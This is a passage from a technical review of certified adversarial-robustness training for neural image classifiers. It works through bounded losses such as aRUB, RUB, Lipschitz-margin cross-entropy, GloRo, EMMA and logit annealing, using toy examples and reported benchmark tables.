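d_k(x + δ) = d_k(x) + g_k · δ,

where δ is the perturbation and g_k is the gradient of d_k at the original input x. aRUB applies this formula to the whole perturbation set, including the parts where ReLUs switch.

A linear function is easy to maximize over a ball. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ (the paper's symbol for the radius), the attacker moves every pixel by ρ in the harmful direction, which adds ρ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An ℓ1 ball limits the total change over all pixels to ρ. The best attack then spends the whole allowance on the most sensitive pixel, which adds ρ times the gradient's largest absolute value. In general, the increase is ρ‖g_k‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of the norm ‖·‖_p that defines the ball, with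 1/p + 1/q = 1. aRUB puts the results into the cross-entropy:

ln(1 + Σ e^(d_k(x) + ρ‖g_k‖_q)).

For the toy image (0.6, 0.4), the differences are −1.5 for dog and −3 for ship, with gradients (0, 10) and (−10, 10). At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the estimated limits are −1.5 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.5 and −3 + 0.1 × 20 = −1. Both limits are exact, and the estimated loss of 0.680 equals the true worst case.

A simpler method is to linearize the loss itself and minimize L + ρ‖∇L‖_q, which Bertsimas and colleagues used as a baseline. The gradient of the cross-entropy is the sum of the two gradients above, weighted by the probabilities of dog and ship:

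0.175 × (0, 10) + 0.039 × (−10, 10) = (−0.39, 2.14).

Its absolute values sum to 2.54, so the estimate is 0.241 + 0.1 × 2.54 = 0.495, well below the true 0.680.

The baseline is too low because cross-entropy is convex even where the scores are linear. Its tangent lies below it, so linearizing the loss never overestimates the worst case if no ReLU switches anywhere in the perturbation set. aRUB linearizes only the scores. If no ReLU switches, its limits are exact and the 2018 theorem makes the result a valid upper bound.

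### When the estimate is too low

aRUB gives no guarantee if ReLUs switch. Suppose the toy image (0.4, 0.45) also shows a cat. Both hidden units are inactive there, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and all gradients are zero. aRUB therefore returns the ordinary loss, 0.551, whatever the radius. But at (0.5, 0.55), within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the second unit is active, the dog score is 0.75 and the loss is 0.764. At a radius of 0.2, the attacker can reach (0.6, 0.65), which the network classifies as a dog, but aRUB's limits are still −1 for both incorrect classes.

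Bertsimas and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing aRUB's loss with the loss that PGD found on 46 classification data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data. They repeated the comparison every 500 training steps for every network they trained. The table shows how often aRUB's loss was higher.

| Perturbation set | ρ = 0 | 0.0008 to 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
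|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | 94% | 99% | 95% | 86% | 81% | 79% |
| ℓ1 ball | 93.3% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

At ρ = 0, both losses equal the ordinary loss, so the shortfall there presumably comes from ties and rounding. The ℓ1 results look better partly because an ℓ1 ball is much smaller than an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius.

PGD is a weak check on an upper bound, because an estimate can exceed the loss that PGD finds and still be below the true maximum. An estimate below the PGD loss must be too low, and at an ℓ∞ radius of 1, aRUB was too low in at least 21% of the comparisons. The comparisons also used average losses, so estimates that were too high for some examples could hide estimates that were too low for others.

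Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that aRUB usually overestimates the worst-case loss because even a bound computed from exact score differences would be too high, and this gap offsets errors in the linearization. With two classes, there is no such gap.

### A provable bound for ℓ1 perturbations

RUB replaces the estimates with valid bounds. In a network with one hidden layer, each score difference is a weighted sum of ReLUs plus a constant. The terms with positive weights are convex functions of the input, and those with negative weights are concave.

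The next step uses conjugate functions, a standard tool for writing a curved function in terms of linear ones. The convex conjugate of a function f is

f*(v) = max over a of [va − f(a)],

and a closed convex function equals the conjugate of its conjugate. For f(a) = w max(0, a) with w ≥ 0, the conjugate is 0 when v lies between 0 and w, and infinite otherwise. Taking the conjugate again and writing v = sw gives

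w max(0, a) = max over s from 0 to 1 of swa.

The concave terms have a matching form:

−w max(0, a) = min over t from 0 to 1 of −twa.

Any fixed t between 0 and 1 therefore gives an upper bound on a concave term. RUB sets t = 1 for ReLUs that are active at the original input and t = 0 for the rest. The concave terms become linear and the convex terms stay exact, so the sum is a convex function of the input that bounds d_k from above.

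A convex function reaches its maximum over an ℓ1 ball at one of the ball's corners, because every other point in the ball is a weighted average of corners. Each corner changes a single input value by +ρ or −ρ, so the ball around an input with M values has 2M corners. RUB evaluates the convex function at all of them and takes the highest result as U_k. The paper derives the same formula from the dual norm, which for ℓ1 is a maximum over 2M signed entries.

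The argument needs ℓ1 because an ℓ1 ball in M dimensions has only 2M corners, few enough to check. An ℓ∞ ball has 2^M, which is far too many, and an ℓ2 ball has none. The ℓ1 ball has 1,568 corners for a 784-pixel MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Even so, the network has to process 196,608 points for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, which takes a lot of memory.

For the toy image (0.4, 0.45) and an ℓ1 radius of 0.2, RUB gives the true worst-case loss, while aRUB underestimates it. The first hidden unit is inactive, so t = 0 and the function for dog is max(0, u₂) − 1. At the four corners, (0.6, 0.45), (0.2, 0.45), (0.4, 0.65) and (0.4, 0.25), it equals −0.25, −1, −0.25 and −1. The limit for dog is therefore −0.25. The limit for ship is −1, so RUB bounds the loss at 0.764, which the network reaches at (0.4, 0.65). aRUB still gives 0.551.

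RUB can be loose when a ReLU that was active at the original input switches off. At (0.6, 0.4) with an ℓ1 radius of 0.3, the function for ship is −2u₁ − 1. At (0.3, 0.4), u₁ is −0.5, so the function rises to 0, although the true difference never exceeds −1.

For deeper networks, RUB carries two functions per hidden unit. If a_j is the input to a ReLU, A_j is an upper bound on a_j and B_j an upper bound on −a_j. A unit i in the next layer, with weights w_ij and constant b_i, then has

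A_i = Σ w_ij max(0, A_j) + Σ |w_ij| t_j B_j + b_i,

where the first sum is over the positive weights and the second over the negative ones. B_i swaps the two groups of weights and subtracts b_i. All these functions are convex in the input, so checking the corners is still enough. The appendix derives the result from a chain of equalities, one of which is in general only an inequality when there are several hidden layers. It points in the right direction, so the bound is still valid.

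Bertsimas and colleagues say their approach uses neither convex relaxations nor separate bounds for each layer. RUB does not need numerical limits on hidden units, but replacing −max(0, a) by −ta is equivalent to using the linear lower bound max(0, a) ≥ ta, and CROWN relaxes ReLUs with the same lines for t = 0 and t = 1. RUB's advantage over intervals is that A and B remain functions of the pixels, so the bound accounts for how the units depend on the same input.

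### Accuracy under attack

Bertsimas and colleagues trained more than 40,000 networks on the 46 UCI data sets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The main experiments used three hidden layers of 200 units each. For every combination of method, attack and radius, they picked the training settings, including the training radius, that worked best on validation data, so two figures for the same method may come from different networks.

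They compared their methods with ordinary training, the linearized loss, Wong and Kolter's method, and adversarial training with either PGD or a faster single-step attack. All of these except ordinary training used ℓ∞ perturbations. The comparison did not include IBP or CROWN-IBP, the stronger certified methods at large ℓ∞ radii.

On the UCI data, aRUB and PGD training had the best average ranks at radii below 0.1. PGD training ranked best over a short range above 0.1, and RUB ranked best at the largest radii. Against ℓ2 attacks of radius 10, RUB was more than 15% better than PGD training on 8 data sets and worse on only 3.

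The next table shows accuracy on images under ℓ∞ attacks. Each entry is the lower of the accuracies under PGD and a single-step attack. The aRUB column is for the ℓ∞ version.

| Dataset and radius | RUB | aRUB | Linearized loss | PGD training | Wong and Kolter | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 86.09% | 96.95% | 84.69% | 96.99% | 90.78% | 81.91% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 68.52% | 89.96% | 65.08% | 93.16% | 37.81% | 23.28% |
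| MNIST, 5 | 27.15% | 23.24% | 24.73% | 25.35% | 24.88% | 9.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 65.08% | 79.80% | 56.80% | 80.43% | 67.15% | 58.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 56.17% | 67.93% | 30.20% | 73.09% | 23.87% | 21.80% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5 | 37.77% | 10.00% | 19.06% | 18.52% | 16.21% | 10.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 45.08% | 42.54% | 39.22% | 46.33% | 41.76% | 39.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 21.64% | 29.06% | 9.34% | 25.31% | 11.56% | 9.92% |

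aRUB was far better than the linearized loss at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, as the toy example would suggest. It was close to PGD training at 0.1 but fell behind at 0.3. At still larger radii, its linear approximation broke down and even the linearized loss beat it. RUB, which trains against ℓ1 perturbations, lost clearly to PGD training at 0.1 and 0.3.

RUB's lead at the largest radii is doubtful. The pixel values were either scaled from 0 to 1 or standardized, and in both cases an ℓ∞ ball of radius 5 contains every possible image. A network that gives more than one answer can then be fooled on every image, and a network that always gives the same answer is right about 10% of the time. RUB's 37.77% on Fashion-MNIST therefore cannot be its true robust accuracy. Bertsimas and colleagues ran the attacks with a software library's default settings, and the attacks must have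 missed many successful perturbations. The same weakness may well have inflated the results at other large radii, including those on the UCI data.

The paper also reports that robust training improved accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 46% to 47%, while the other methods reached about 50% to 54%. But the robust methods had an extra setting to tune, the training radius, which could be as small as 0.00001. The result may show only that mild regularization helps a fully connected network on CIFAR-10.

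RUB needed too much memory for the convolutional networks, so that comparison includes only aRUB, PGD training and ordinary training. Against ℓ2 attacks of radius 5 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 version of aRUB reached 35.35% accuracy, compared with 29.10% for PGD training. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD training did better, reaching 67.54%, compared with 60.23% for the ℓ∞ version of aRUB and 54.80% for the ℓ1 version.

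Speed depended on the size of the input:

| Training method | Batches per second, UCI | Batches per second, images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 712.6 | 473 |
| Linearized loss | 465 | 343.5 |
| aRUB, ℓ∞ | 18.8 | 56.4 |
| RUB | 65.1 | 4.8 |
| PGD | 4.5 | 3.7 |

RUB was more than three times as fast as aRUB on the UCI data, which have few input values. On images it was about twelve times slower than aRUB, because the corners of a batch no longer all fit in memory at once. Wong and Kolter's method processed 12.2 batches of images per second.

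### Certified accuracy against ℓ1 attacks

The certificates are better evidence for RUB because they do not depend on the strength of an attack. Bertsimas and colleagues computed RUB's limits for networks from several training methods and counted the test images for which no limit was positive. aRUB here refers to the ℓ1 version.

| Dataset and ℓ1 radius | RUB | aRUB | PGD training | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
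| MNIST, 0.28 | 97.46% | 98.20% | 98.36% | 97.54% |
| MNIST, 2.8 | 97.11% | 96.48% | 95.55% | 93.87% |
| MNIST, 28 | 74.96% | 26.05% | 11.60% | 10.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.28 | 89.49% | 89.73% | 87.85% | 87.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2.8 | 86.02% | 85.59% | 78.75% | 77.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 28 | 66.95% | 47.54% | 15.55% | 9.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.55 | 48.91% | 51.33% | 49.26% | 44.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.54 | 45.66% | 43.36% | 37.42% | 37.19% |
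| CIFAR-10, 27.71 | 32.85% | 27.19% | 14.02% | 9.02% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 2.8 lets the attacker turn almost three black pixels white, or spread the same total change over more pixels. At this radius, RUB's bounds certify most images even for an ordinarily trained network. At 28, the training method makes a large difference, and the figures near 10% are no better than a network would get by always giving the same answer.

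The paper concludes that RUB gives the best guarantees on all three data sets, but this holds only at the larger radii. At the smallest radius in each group above, aRUB certified more images than RUB, and so did PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The comparison also favours RUB, because it checks every network with the bound that RUB minimizes during training.

The certified results lack the most informative comparison, which is with Wong and Kolter's method. Their networks appear only in the tests under attack, although their bound can also handle ℓ1 perturbations if the backward pass adds ρ times the largest coefficient instead of ρ times the sum. The ℓ1 results also cannot substitute for the ℓ∞ results of earlier methods, because an ℓ1 ball of radius 28 around an MNIST image contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 28/784, or about 0.036.

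### Later use of aRUB

In a later paper, *Holistic Deep Learning*, Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues from the same group (2021) combined the approximate method, aRUB, with two other goals, sparsity (many weights are zero) and stability (accuracy depends little on which part of the data the network trains on). They chose aRUB because it is simple and fast. They acknowledged that the formula is not always an upper bound, and wrote that adversarial training or a true upper bound might be more appropriate for large perturbation sets.

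With a larger convolutional network, aRUB alone raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from 49.6% to 78.4% at a radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01, it had almost no effect (27.1% compared with 26.7%), while all three goals together reached 30.6%. Training with aRUB took 2.7 times as long as ordinary training on average, whereas the speeds in the earlier paper imply a factor of about 38 on the UCI data and 8 on images. The added training time evidently depends heavily on the implementation. The later paper measured robustness only with PGD and reported no certificates.

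## Choosing the loss for networks with a Lipschitz bound, 2018 to 2026

A Lipschitz constant removes the need to compute new limits for every image, as IBP and the dual bound do. If a network's score vector is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, moving any image by a distance ε moves the scores by at most Lε. The bounded loss then requires only the ordinary scores, L and ε. But the bound is useful only if L is small, and a small L also keeps the score differences small, so the choice of loss matters more than in an ordinary network.

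Most of this work uses an ℓ2 ball, which contains every image within Euclidean distance ε of the original. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. At 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 levels or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 levels each.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a bounded loss

No single score can move by more than Lε. If we bound the scores separately, the correct score may fall by Lε while an incorrect one rises by Lε, so their difference may rise by 2Lε. But these two changes together would move the list of scores by √2·Lε, which is more than the network allows. Let Δz be the change in the scores. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

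Δz_k − Δz_y ≤ √2·‖Δz‖₂ ≤ √2·Lε.

In the worst case, the incorrect score rises by Lε/√2 and the correct score falls by the same amount. We can therefore set U_k = d_k + √2·Lε, and the 2018 theorem gives

worst-case cross-entropy ≤ ln(1 + e^(√2·Lε) Σ e^(d_k)).

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed adding √2·Lε to every incorrect score before computing the cross-entropy, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound and ε is the largest allowed input change. Because cross-entropy is translation-invariant, subtracting the same amount from the correct score gives the same result. The Lipschitz bound also provides a certificate, since no allowed change can alter a prediction whose score leads all others by more than √2·Lε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the factor √2 to 2^(1/q) for ℓp norms, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is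 2 for ℓ∞ because an ℓ∞ bound lets every score move by the full Lε at once.

The Lipschitz constant of an affine layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. In the toy network, this is 5√2 for the first layer and √2 for the second. A ReLU never increases distances, so L is at most 5√2 × √2 = 10. With ε = 0.1, each score of the image (0.6, 0.4) moves by at most 1.

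As with elision, merging the last layer with the subtraction gives tighter limits. The constant for d_k, K_yk, is ‖w_k − w_y‖₂ times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. Here w_k is the vector of last-layer weights for class k. The constant is √2 × 5√2 = 10 for dog and 2 × 5√2 ≈ 14.1 for ship.

| Source of the limits | Limit on d_dog | Limit on d_ship | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, 2Lε | 0.5 | −1 | 1.104 |
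| Differences, √2·Lε | −0.086 | −1.586 | 0.753 |
| One constant per difference | −0.5 | −1.586 | 0.594 |
| True maxima | −0.5 | −1.586 | 0.594 |

The limits in the third row are exact, but the true worst-case cross-entropy is only 0.563 because no single image reaches both maxima. The loss can overestimate the worst case by more when there are more classes. Raising all K − 1 differences by the same amount a requires moving the scores by at least a√((K − 1)/K), so a is at most Lε√(K/(K − 1)). With ten classes, that is 1.05Lε, but the loss adds 1.41Lε to every difference.

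### A ball and a box

The product of the layer constants ignores which ReLUs are active near the image. Lee, Lee and Park's *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020) combined this product with interval arithmetic to recover some of that information. Their method carries both a ball and a box through the network. At each layer, it multiplies the ball's radius by the layer's Lipschitz constant. It computes one box by interval arithmetic and another by enclosing the image of the ball, then keeps their intersection. The printed formula, however, takes the larger upper limit and the smaller lower limit, which gives a box containing both. That would still be valid, but looser. Before the last layer, a short iterative algorithm maximizes each score difference over the intersection of the ball and the box.

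Adding the box tightens the bound for the toy image (0.4, 0.45), where both hidden units are inactive and the scores are 1, 0 and 0. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the ball alone allows hidden values within 0.707 of zero, including negative ones. The limits are then 0 for dog and 0.414 for ship, so the certificate fails and the cross-entropy bound is 1.257. The box restricts both hidden values to between 0 and 0.457. This lowers the limits to −0.543 for dog and −1 for ship, and the cross-entropy bound to 0.667, which is the true worst case.

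Lee and colleagues put these limits into ordinary cross-entropy, which is monotonic and translation-invariant, and credited the resulting bound to Wong and Kolter. Their improvements came from better limits rather than a different loss. Adding the box shortened the translation from the original scores to the worst-case ones by 25% to 55% on average. Training was over 12 times as fast as with the faster version of the dual bound, with similar certified accuracy and higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, they certified 20.1% of test images at a radius of 36/255.

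### The scale of the scores

A translation-invariant loss does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount, but it still depends on their scale. An ordinary network can learn whatever scale suits the loss by enlarging its last-layer weights, but a network with a fixed Lipschitz bound L cannot. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Pay attention to your loss* that if training drives an unconstrained two-class network's cross-entropy to zero, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

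To certify an image at a radius of 36/255, a 1-Lipschitz network must score the correct class at least √2 × 0.141 = 0.2 above every other class. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one leads each of the others by exactly 0.2. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + 9e^(−0.2)) = 2.12, compared with 2.30 for a ten-way tie. The gradient with respect to the correct score is −0.88 for this image and −0.90 for the tied one, so training pushes the correct score up almost as strongly for an image that just reaches the certification threshold as for one the network can't classify. If we multiply the scores by 20, the tied image's loss stays at 2.30, but the other image's loss falls to 0.15.

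A large lead is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network's lead of 10.2 disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies the same image to a radius of about 0.24.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant L does not restrict which classifications a network can represent, because dividing all of a network's scores by L leaves its predictions unchanged. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels. They attributed the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks partly to the default scale of the loss.

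They controlled this scale with a temperature τ that multiplies the scores, so changing τ is equivalent to changing L. As τ grows, minimizing the loss comes closer to maximizing accuracy on the training data. When τ is very small, the cross-entropy for K classes is approximately

ln K + (τ/K) Σ d_k.

This is a linear function of the differences, so a larger lead on an easy image can compensate for a mistake on a hard one. With two classes, for example, leads of 1 on nine images and −0.5 on a tenth give a lower average loss than leads of 0.3 on all ten. Béthune and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small τ, the classifier with the lowest loss has the largest average certified radius, where the radius counts as negative for mistakes. They also proved that this classifier's error can be close to 50% even if the two classes do not overlap.

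In experiments on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks, changing the temperature τ or the hinge loss's margin traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy. At the settings that most favoured clean accuracy, a network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on unaltered images. A larger τ also widened the gap between training and validation accuracy.

Since a positive temperature preserves both properties, the 2018 theorem gives a valid bound for every τ and does not favour any of them.

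### Offset and temperature together

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, made both the scale and the required lead adjustable. Their loss subtracts an offset m from the correct score and divides the scores by a temperature t. In terms of differences, it is

t ln(1 + Σ e^((d_k + m)/t)).

The temperature t corresponds to 1/τ in Béthune's notation. The loss is monotonic and translation-invariant for any m and t. If the offset m is at least √2·Lε, which Brau and colleagues give as a typical choice, the loss is an upper bound on the worst-case value of the same loss without the offset. With a smaller offset, the loss still encourages a lead for the correct class but is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

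As t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss max(0, m + the largest d_k), and it never exceeds it by more than t ln K. A small t also reduces the gap between classes. With exact limits, this gap is less than ln(K − 1) for ordinary cross-entropy and less than t ln(K − 1) for this loss. But a small t concentrates the gradient on the closest rival and gives almost none to images whose correct class leads by more than m. According to Brau and colleagues, a larger t improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

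Published results on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. Prach and Lampert's largest network had a clean accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 78.5% for a large network from the same year that used CPL layers. The two networks' certified accuracies were nearly equal at 36/255, at 64.0% and 64.4%, but at 108/255 Prach and Lampert's network reached 49.0% and the CPL network reached 33.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the layers also differed.

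### A clipped hinge for ℓ∞-distance nets

An ℓ2 certificate gives little protection against the usual ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 includes images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from its center, more than twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Networks designed for the ℓ∞ norm certify robustness in that norm directly. In an ℓ∞-distance net, each unit computes ‖x − w‖_∞ + b, the largest absolute difference between an input value and its weight, plus a constant. Every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, so the network certifies a correct prediction at radius ε if the correct class's output exceeds every other output by more than 2ε.

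The first version of these networks used a hinge loss, max(0, θ + the largest d_k), and reached a certified accuracy of only 33.30% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attributed this to the way the loss interacted with the training procedure. The ℓ∞ distance gives a nonzero gradient to very few weights, so training started with a smoother ℓp distance, with p = 8, and raised p gradually to 1,000. At p = 8, the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is about 568 instead of 1. A lead of θ therefore guarantees very little robustness early in training, and the leads collapsed as p rose.

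By the end of training, only 1.62% of training images had a lead above θ = 80/255. For the rest, the hinge loss was linear in the lead, so training increased the average lead, as cross-entropy does at a very small τ. A lower θ, closer to the 16/255 needed for certification, made the results worse.

The replacement combines two losses:

λ × cross-entropy(s·z) + min(1, max(0, 1 + (the largest d_k)/θ)).

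The factor s is a learned temperature. The second term is a hinge loss clipped at 1, so it gives no gradient for misclassified images and serves to make correct predictions robust. The weight λ falls towards zero as p rises, which shifts the emphasis from accuracy to certified robustness.

The sum is monotonic and translation-invariant because both terms are. The formula does not add 2ε to the scores, so its value is not generally an upper bound on its own worst case. However, with ε = 8/255 and θ = 48/255, an uncertified image has a lead of at most 16/255, so its clipped hinge is at least 1 − 16/48 = 2/3. The average clipped hinge multiplied by 1.5 is therefore an upper bound on the certified error, which is the share of uncertified images.

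Zhang and colleagues compared five losses on the same architecture and tuned each one separately:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, θ = 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy with temperature | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with temperature and offset, θ = 32/255 | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fixed λ | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, falling λ | 54.30% | 40.06% |

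All five losses are monotonic and translation-invariant, yet their certified accuracies differ by almost seven points. Adding only the offset to cross-entropy raised certified accuracy by less than two points, and replacing the offset with the clipped hinge raised it by more than four. The clipped hinge without cross-entropy left accuracy at 10%, because misclassified images provided no training signal. Longer training explains little of the gain, since the final loss still reached 39.61% with 800 passes over the data instead of 1,300.

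The choice of loss mattered more for the ℓ∞-distance net than in Gowal and colleagues' comparison of cross-entropy and softplus in interval-based training. The net's certified accuracy of 40.06% is also higher than the 35.8% of De Palma's 2026 network at the same radius, although De Palma measured it on only 500 images. But at 2/255, the net's certified accuracy was 54.12%, well below the 62.7% that methods based on intervals and attacks later reached.

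### An extra class, or an offset for every class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned certification into part of the classification task. Their method, GloRo, adds an artificial class, ⊥, which stands for "not certified". If j is the class with the highest ordinary score, the score of ⊥ is

z_⊥ = max over k ≠ j of (z_k + εK_jk),

where K_jk is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of classes j and k. If z_⊥ is lower than z_j, no other class can overtake j within the radius. Training minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy over all K + 1 classes. Gradients also pass through the constants, so the loss itself pushes the network towards a smaller Lipschitz constant, without special layers.

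The loss is translation-invariant because adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to z_⊥. If all the Lipschitz constants are equal, the loss is also monotonic, since z_⊥ is then the second-highest score plus a constant, and raising a score never lowers the second-highest. With different Lipschitz constants, monotonicity can fail when the predicted class changes. Suppose cat, the correct class, and dog both have scores very close to 0, ship has −0.1, and εK is 2 for cat and ship and 1 for the other two pairs. While cat is slightly ahead, z_⊥ is 1.9. Raising dog's score slightly above cat's lowers z_⊥ to 1, which lowers the loss.

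Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, identified a practical weakness of GloRo. Its extra class involves only one rival class at a time, and that rival often changes. During the first 100 passes over Tiny ImageNet, the closest rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of training images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Training against the new rival could therefore undo progress against the previous one.

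Their replacement, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), gives every incorrect class its own offset:

ln(1 + Σ e^(d_k + ε_k K_yk)).

Here ε_k is the radius to which the network currently certifies the correct class against class k, clipped to between 0 and the target ε. This gives three cases. If class k is already ahead of the correct class, its difference stays the same. If it is behind by less than εK_yk, its difference becomes 0. If it is further behind, the loss adds the full εK_yk.

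This rule never lowers a difference when d_k rises, so the value of EMMA has both properties. However, training doesn't use the gradient of this value, because it treats ε_k as a constant. In the middle case, the value doesn't depend on d_k, but training still pushes class k down as if it were tied.

The toy image (0.6, 0.4) shows how these losses differ from an upper bound. The network is robust on this image up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.15.

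| Loss | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, offset √2·Lε | 0.753 | 1.726 |
| Cross-entropy, full offset εK_yk for each class | 0.594 | 1.250 |
| GloRo | 0.631 | 1.072 |
| EMMA | 0.594 | 1.045 |
| True worst-case cross-entropy | 0.563 | 1.104 |

At ε = 0.2, GloRo and EMMA are both below the true worst case, which occurs at (0.6, 0.6). GloRo applies the offset to only one rival, and EMMA reduces it for dog because the network can't certify the image against dog at that radius. So neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy. But both are at least ln 2 for every image that the network misclassifies or fails to certify, so dividing their average by ln 2 gives an upper bound on the certified error.

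Hu and colleagues reported that networks trained with EMMA reached certified accuracies of 70.1% on CIFAR-10, 33.6% on Tiny ImageNet and 35.0% on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. The ImageNet result was the first at that scale from a fast deterministic method. It also depended on a new architecture, LiResNet, whose Lipschitz constant is easier to bound when the network is deep, so these figures do not show how much EMMA contributed.

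### Logit annealing

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can't give the correct class a large lead over the runner-up on every image. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that training should therefore stop increasing leads that are already large. An earlier loss kept pushing them higher by subtracting a multiple of the lead from the cross-entropy for every correctly classified image, a term called certificate regularization. This loss is monotonic and translation-invariant, but the gradient of the extra term does not shrink as the lead grows. In one comparison by Lai and colleagues, no training image reached a lead above 2.0 with this loss, even when they gave the extra term more weight.

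Their logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p_y)^β ln p_y,

where p_y is the correct class's softmax probability after the loss subtracts an offset ξ from the correct score and divides all scores by T. The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − p_y)^β comes from the focal loss and equals 0.59 when p_y = 0.1 but only 0.03 when p_y = 0.5.

The loss is monotonic and translation-invariant because it depends only on p_y and falls as p_y rises. If ξ is large enough, it is also an upper bound on the worst-case value of the same loss without the offset. For a 1-Lipschitz network, even a radius of 108/255 requires an offset of only 0.6.

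The cleanest test changed only the loss in a small convolutional network:

| Dataset | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
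| Tiny ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

The new loss improved certified accuracy in every case, by up to 3.4 points. The annealing may have contributed little. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than a quarter of a point and lowered it at 108/255 from 17.19% to 16.05%. The offset and temperature, which Prach and Lampert had already introduced, probably account for much of the improvement. There is no test with β = 0, which would remove the annealing. On CIFAR-100 at 36/255, the new loss gained between 0 and 1.1 points over certificate regularization, depending on the network's layers and width.

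### Certified accuracy by 2026

Lai and colleagues also trained much larger networks, some with extra images from a generative model. Their results make it possible to estimate the effects of data, loss and architecture by adding them one at a time to LiResNet:

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 36/255 | ImageNet, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
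| LiResNet | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% | 47.3% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| + generated images | 87.0% | 78.1% | 53.1% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| + logit annealing | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% | 51.0% | 39.4% | 20.6% |
| + new architecture | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |

On CIFAR-10, four million generated images added 8.3 points at 36/255, while the new architecture added 0.2 and the new loss added nothing. The loss helped more on ImageNet, where it added 1.0 point at 36/255 and 1.7 at 108/255, while two million generated images added 3.1 and 2.0. Without generated images, the loss accounted for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained on ImageNet at 36/255. Lai and colleagues combined logit annealing with EMMA in these large networks, so the gains from the loss do not measure the effect of logit annealing alone.

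More data may not keep helping at this rate. In their 2026 survey, Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of this size needs twice as many images as the one before. Brau and colleagues chose not to rank methods, because the best choice depends on the radius, the architecture and the available computing power. Lai and colleagues' results support this caution. Among the networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, Prach and Lampert's 2022 network still had the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, at 49.0%, but the lowest clean accuracy.

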